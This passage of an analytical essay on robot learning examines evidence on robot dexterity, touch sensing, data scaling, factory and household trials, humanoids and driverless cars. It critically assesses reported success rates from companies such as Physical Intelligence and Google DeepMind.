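Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 separately for each task. Most tasks took under nine hours of data; the sock, for example, took about eight. The average success rate was 52%, and average task progress was 72%. If each task had the same number of attempts, failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average ((72 − 52) ÷ 48 ≈ 0.42), so the robots were often well into a task when they failed. The company says it could have done more to raise the success rate, for instance by letting the robots learn from practice.

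For comparison, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had no robot pre-training. It never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%. The company concludes that large-scale robot pre-training is "essential for this result".

This experiment is the most direct evidence so far for the missing-data explanation. A model trained on web data could not learn the sock task from a few hours of examples, while one also trained on many other physical tasks often could, so what it learned from those tasks evidently carried over. But RT-2 also started from an ordinary vision-language model, and it learned to control a robot well from 17 months of recordings. The comparison model might likewise have succeeded with far more than nine hours of data per task. The experiment therefore suggests that broad robot data can replace a great deal of task-specific data,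 but it doesn't show how much broad data a robot needs.

The company also chose and ran the comparison itself, and an outside team might have got better results from the weaker model. Because the model was fine-tuned separately for each task, the results show that it is quick to train on a new chore, not that one robot can do ten chores on request. The word "essential" may also be out of date if GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41% on XDOF's real-robot tasks with little robot training.

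The speed astonished Holson, but he is cautious about what follows. He told Scientific American that a policy might fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data. A task learned from nine hours of data would then need 900 hours after two such steps. π0.5's performance in unfamiliar homes suggests that such steps are possible, though tidying a bedroom demands less precision than turning a key. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He points out that Waymo had cars driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024.

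### Whether robots need touch

In the same month as Holson's challenge, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies hoping to teach humanoids to use their hands from videos of people were collecting the wrong data. He said human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which video leaves out and which nobody yet knows how to record well. For example, a person with numbed fingertips takes far longer to strike a match, even with perfect eyesight.

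Holson had also thought a robot would need to sense force to handle the key and the peanut butter, which is partly why he included them. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had no force sensors. They have a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, which shows the rubber of the gripper bending and the object giving way. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife flexing and the bread flattening.

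This disproves the strong claim that such tasks need touch sensors. It is weaker evidence against Brooks's argument, which was about humanoid hands learning from videos of people, whereas Physical Intelligence used simple grippers and demonstrations recorded on robots. Cameras also can't help when the object is out of view, as with keys in a pocket, and Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will handle that. Touch might still be the easiest way to get from 52% to the reliability a household would expect, though Holson objects that touch sensors are expensive, delicate and far less developed than cameras.

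### Separating the body from the policy

A robot may fail because of its body or its policy, and teleoperation helps to tell which. If a person can do a task by steering the robot remotely, the robot's motors, joints and grippers are good enough for it. A person's failure doesn't show that the hardware is inadequate, since clumsy controls alone may have caused it.

The robot failed two of the gold tasks in the Robot Olympics because of its hardware. No policy could get its gripper into a sleeve, and the orange task needed only a metal tool. For the other tasks, the training data consisted of people doing them through a robot, hundreds of times per task by Holson's account. The hardware could evidently do those tasks, so most of the failures on them probably came from the policy. If the operators felt nothing through the controls, as is common, their demonstrations also show that people can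 do these tasks through the robot by sight alone. That would suggest that the failures came mainly from gaps in what the policy had learned rather than from the sensors.

Google DeepMind has published a rough measurement of the same gap. Its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, watches the scene and instructs the person or model controlling the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that the planner scored 74% when it directed a human teleoperator and 60% when it directed a VLA on a real robot. Assuming the tasks and the robot were the same, replacing the VLA with a person raised the score by 14 percentage points.

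The previous planner had scored 63.6% with a person and 48.6% with a VLA, a difference of 15 points. Better planning raised both scores by 10 or 11 points and barely changed the gap, roughly as Moravec would have expected. The gap reflects more than motor skill, since a person can also correct a bad instruction. The 26% that failed even with a person in control could be due to the planner, the robot or the operator.

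### Gemini Robotics by task

In July 2026, DeepMind published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 on eleven separate tasks, whereas most companies publish only videos of their robots or a single average success rate. The model was DeepMind's first to control a whole humanoid, including the legs (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The same trained model ran on every robot in the table. The figures are from DeepMind's chart, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

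| Robot | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | Picking things up from a shelf 76.3%, from a table 68.4%, from the floor 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb 92%, tying a trash bag 44%, ziplock bag 40%, screwing in a bulb 36%, using a dustpan 32% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion 89.6%, gathering varied tools into kits 78.9%, general picking and placing 74.2% |

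The same hand removed a light bulb 92% of the time and inserted one 36% of the time, though most people would call these the same chore in opposite directions. To insert a bulb, the robot has to line up the thread and keep it aligned while turning, and small errors that don't matter during removal can jam the bulb as it goes in.

The grippers did better at precise insertion than at general picking and placing, so precision does not seem to be the only difficulty. Variety probably matters as much, since an insertion task repeats nearly the same movement and general picking does not. The results for hands and grippers come from different tasks, so they cannot show that five fingers are worse than two. In its caption to the chart, DeepMind says that work with many fingers "remains challenging".

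DeepMind followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. (A trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines belongs with robots at work.)

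These gains are large, but the report does not give the baseline they are measured against. If the baseline was the July model, doubling its dustpan score would give 64%. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page that the model "unlocks human-level dexterity" with hands that have 22 separately moving joints. In July, hands of that type failed more than half the time on four of five tasks, so the claim needs success rates for individual tasks to support it.

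### What more data buys

If missing data is the main obstacle, robots should improve steadily as they get more of it. Google DeepMind tested this by adapting a smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, to two robots that were not in its original training. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) plots this model's and its predecessor's success against the average hours of data per task.

| Robot | Model | Least data | Most data |
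|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

More data helped in every case, but it helped the newer model far more. On the SO101, the newer model gained about 47 points and the older one about 7. The value of an hour of robot data therefore depends on the model, so Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years, which counts only hours, could shrink a good deal as models improve. Parada says that adapting the model to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples. According to the same DeepMind document, the model still has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints.

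Skills can also move from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence's newest named model, π0.7, released in April 2026, learned to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade arms and then folded them on two industrial arms (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Physical Intelligence*, 2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other work but had never seen a folding demonstration on them. This goes beyond RT-2, which recognised new objects but repeated familiar movements. However, π0.7 still needed folding demonstrations on another robot.

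In October Physical Intelligence let outside developers fine-tune its latest models. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the difficulties varied by task, from an inside-out garment to an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop, but the remedy was much the same. Developers recorded demonstrations, trained the model, watched where it failed and recorded more demonstrations of those cases. One firm, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. That effort is easier to justify for a factory that will repeat the job thousands of times than for a household that wants a jar opened once.

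Videos of people would be the cheapest source of new movements, and Brohan and colleagues suggested them in 2023 as a way past RT-2's main limit. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pre-trained on more than a million hours of video filmed from people's own point of view. This is about 114 years of footage, over a hundred times the length of the largest robot collection in Goldberg's estimate. The company claims to have found the first true scaling law in robotics, a predictable relation between the amount of data and performance. Such a law would be the strongest support yet for the view that robots mainly lack data. It would also count against Brooks, because the videos contain no record of touch. However, a press release is weak evidence for such a law, and the main test is whether a robot can use video to learn a movement that no operator has demonstrated.

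## Robots in factories, homes and on the road

Google DeepMind has also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working car production lines. With Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo 2 humanoid, it put robots in plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

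In July, with the previous model, an Apollo 2 had picked things up from a table only 68.4% of the time. The newer model and the narrower job probably each explain some of the improvement. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that performance rose considerably after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

The 96% is hard to interpret because, as 凤凰网 points out, DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000, it would be between about 95% and 97%. Press accounts also give no count of human interventions. None of the three partners is a neutral judge. Mercedes-Benz has invested in Apptronik, Assembly Magazine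 reports, and its workers taught an earlier Apollo by teleoperation.

### Why the last few per cent matter

A 4% failure rate sounds low, but errors accumulate over a long job. Suppose a chore has 20 steps, each step succeeds 96% of the time regardless of the others, and a single failure spoils the whole. The chance of finishing is:

0.96^20 ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

To finish 99% of the time, the robot would need a success rate per step of:

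0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.9995, or 99.95%.

Failures per step would have to fall from 4 in 100 to about 5 in 10,000, an eightyfold improvement.

In real jobs, a robot can often retry a failed step. If it notices each failure and gets one retry with the same 4% chance of failure, it fails both attempts only 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04), and its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 44% to about 97%. Noticing mistakes may therefore be as useful as avoiding them when the mistakes are harmless, such as dropping a bracket rather than an egg.

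How reliable the robots were also depends on what DeepMind counted as a success. If a success was one correctly placed bracket, the robots made one error in every 25 brackets. If it was a container of, say, 20 brackets with no mistakes, they placed about 99.8% of brackets correctly, which would be close to what a factory needs.

### Where autonomy works

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the reliability of commercial warehouse picking robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. They assessed the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks, using public evidence of its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new places and objects. They left out machines that follow a script or a remote operator, which excludes most of today's industrial robots.

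| Grade in February 2026 | Handling objects | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | Inspection and survey work underwater |
| Pilot deployment | | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
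| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | |

All three navigation tasks had reached real-world use, but only one of the eleven object-handling tasks had. This contrast is slightly exaggerated, because Rivière and Denain chose navigation tasks that were already being commercialised to some degree, a form of the selection problem Narayanan described. They also seem to have graded navigation more generously. They rated carrying a person through a building as a pilot deployment, even though no single robot had shown every skill it requires. Kitchen cleaning also lacked a robot that could do all of it, but they rated it as having significant limits in the laboratory.

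Specific cases support the general conclusion that robots do well where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for human help with the rare item it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Dyna Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, though towels are all much alike. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success in folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

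Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck. They noticed that Physical Intelligence's robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. Such training is less useful in homes than in factories, which can keep the same equipment, because households buy new pans and move the furniture.

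A robot that is three to ten times slower than a person can make up for some of the difference by working 20 hours a day. In that time, it would do less than seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, and two hours at a tenth. A household may not mind if the laundry takes all afternoon, but a factory would have to buy several robots to replace one worker.

Some of the grades are already out of date. In February, no robot had demonstrated closing a trash bag as part of taking out the trash, but by July Gemini Robotics 2 could tie one in 44% of attempts.

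### The 88% failure rate

The most widely quoted figure on household robots comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which puts their success rate on "real household tasks" at 12%. News coverage reported this as an 88% failure rate. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) traces the number to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks.

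The 12% success rate on BEHAVIOR-1K comes from a virtual robot doing realistic chores in simulated houses. The AI Index contrasts it with a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, another simulated test, and attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. The comparison can't show that, because both tests are simulated. The length of the tasks may explain much of the gap. A robot that had to complete 19 short tasks in a row, each with an 89.4% chance of success, would finish about 12% of the time. The 12% figure is therefore decent evidence that robot policies struggle with long chores, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often a robot in someone's kitchen would fail.

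### Humanoids at work

Few humanoids have a documented record of paid work. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). The publisher sells market research on humanoids, so the number should be treated with some caution. It is also small by warehouse standards, since Ambi Robotics' non-humanoid sorting machines have handled a thousand times as many packages.

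Other evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own projects. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. If true, this is more impressive than moving bins, because the connectors hang on cables that twist and sag. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) announces a pilot in which a humanoid called AEON assembles battery modules, and calls an earlier deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a success.

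These claims don't show how many humanoids are in paid, autonomous use. New Market Pitch ranks Unitree and AgiBot as the top shippers of humanoids, but a shipped robot may go to a university or a trade-fair stand. The AI Index, as quoted by Ticong, says that "most company milestones are framed in the future tense" and that companies describe intended uses instead of publishing verified operating data.

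The share of work done by teleoperation is just as uncertain. It matters a great deal for Moravec's paradox because a remotely steered humanoid relies on a person's sensorimotor skill. Loki Robotics, whose wheeled cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, acknowledges that many unusual situations required a remote operator. 1X sells its Neo home humanoid for $20,000, or $500 a month, but Rivière and Denain report that the robot did not appear to be acting autonomously in a demonstration of watering plants.

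Many roboticists doubt that the human shape helps much at present. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said humanoids are "rarely the correct solution for an application". To move a block, a robot on wheels only has to calculate positions, because its base is stable. A humanoid also has to manage forces, speeds and accelerations to avoid falling over. Humanoids have progressed slowly partly because their bodies are harder to control, so their progress is a poor measure of robots in general.

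### Races, boxing matches and videos

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that laundry would be a better test. Running requires balance and the coordination of many joints, but the track is predictable. A shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and it changes shape when the robot lifts it. Fung would rather test whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, recover from its own mistakes and work for hours without help.

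Fung is right about usefulness, but Moravec named mobility as one of the two things machines could not do, and a robot that sprints on two legs is good evidence that this part of his claim has weakened. Biswas credits better hardware and walking controllers that learn in simulation and then run on real robots. He says humanoids have improved sharply at RoboCup, the robot football tournament, and now fall over less. The tournament's trustees play the robots every year, and Biswas says beating them, which used to be trivial, is "getting less easy".

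Public contests at least show the failures. Newman argues that robot companies' videos are a poor measure of progress because viewers may be watching the one success in 100 attempts. The company may also have staged the scene to avoid what the robot can't do, or edited the video to make the robot look faster and more reliable. He advises viewers to ask which difficulties a scene leaves out, such as clutter, floppy materials, or a child running into the kitchen. Even without staging or editing, a robot that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one good take in 20.

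Videos can still show that something is possible. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, and a single genuine success is enough to correct such an underestimate. Longer videos can also give some evidence of reliability. Figure, an American humanoid company, released an uncut hour of its robot sorting packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Rivière and Denain estimate that it worked at about a quarter of a human worker's speed.

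### Driving

Driverless cars have a far stronger record than any humanoid. Driving requires constant perception and movement among people who behave unpredictably. The AI Index reports that in 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provided about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities, and Apollo Go provided 11 million fully driverless rides in China. Stanford HAI calls the early safety records of driverless cars promising, and Waymo's own analyses report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Waymo has an interest in that result, but its analyses rest on much more evidence than any figure for a household robot.

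Driverless rides took a long time to arrive, as Holson's fifteen-year wait for one suggests, and the service is still limited. The AI Index notes that driverless cars mostly operate in places with good weather, and that people off-site can take over when necessary.

Some of the remaining mistakes are closer to failures of common sense than of sensorimotor skill. Robotaxis have driven into roadworks and got in the way of emergency crews, which suggests that they misread the situation rather than steered badly.

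Driving is easier than handling objects in several ways, although driving mistakes can kill. A car has to avoid touching anything except the road, while a robot hand has to touch objects and control the contact. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass, and that simulation is more reliable for navigation than for handling objects. A car also has few controls, essentially steering, acceleration and braking, while one of the hands that Gemini Robotics 2.5 operates has 22 separately moving joints. Lanes, signs and rules limit the variety of situations on the road, and a car that cannot handle one can often stop and wait for help.

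Driving data are also much easier to collect. A driver already uses the machine's own controls, so a car with cameras can record what the driver saw and the exact commands that followed. Drivers produce this paired data, which Goldberg says robots lack, on every ordinary journey, while people washing dishes by hand produce no record of their movements.
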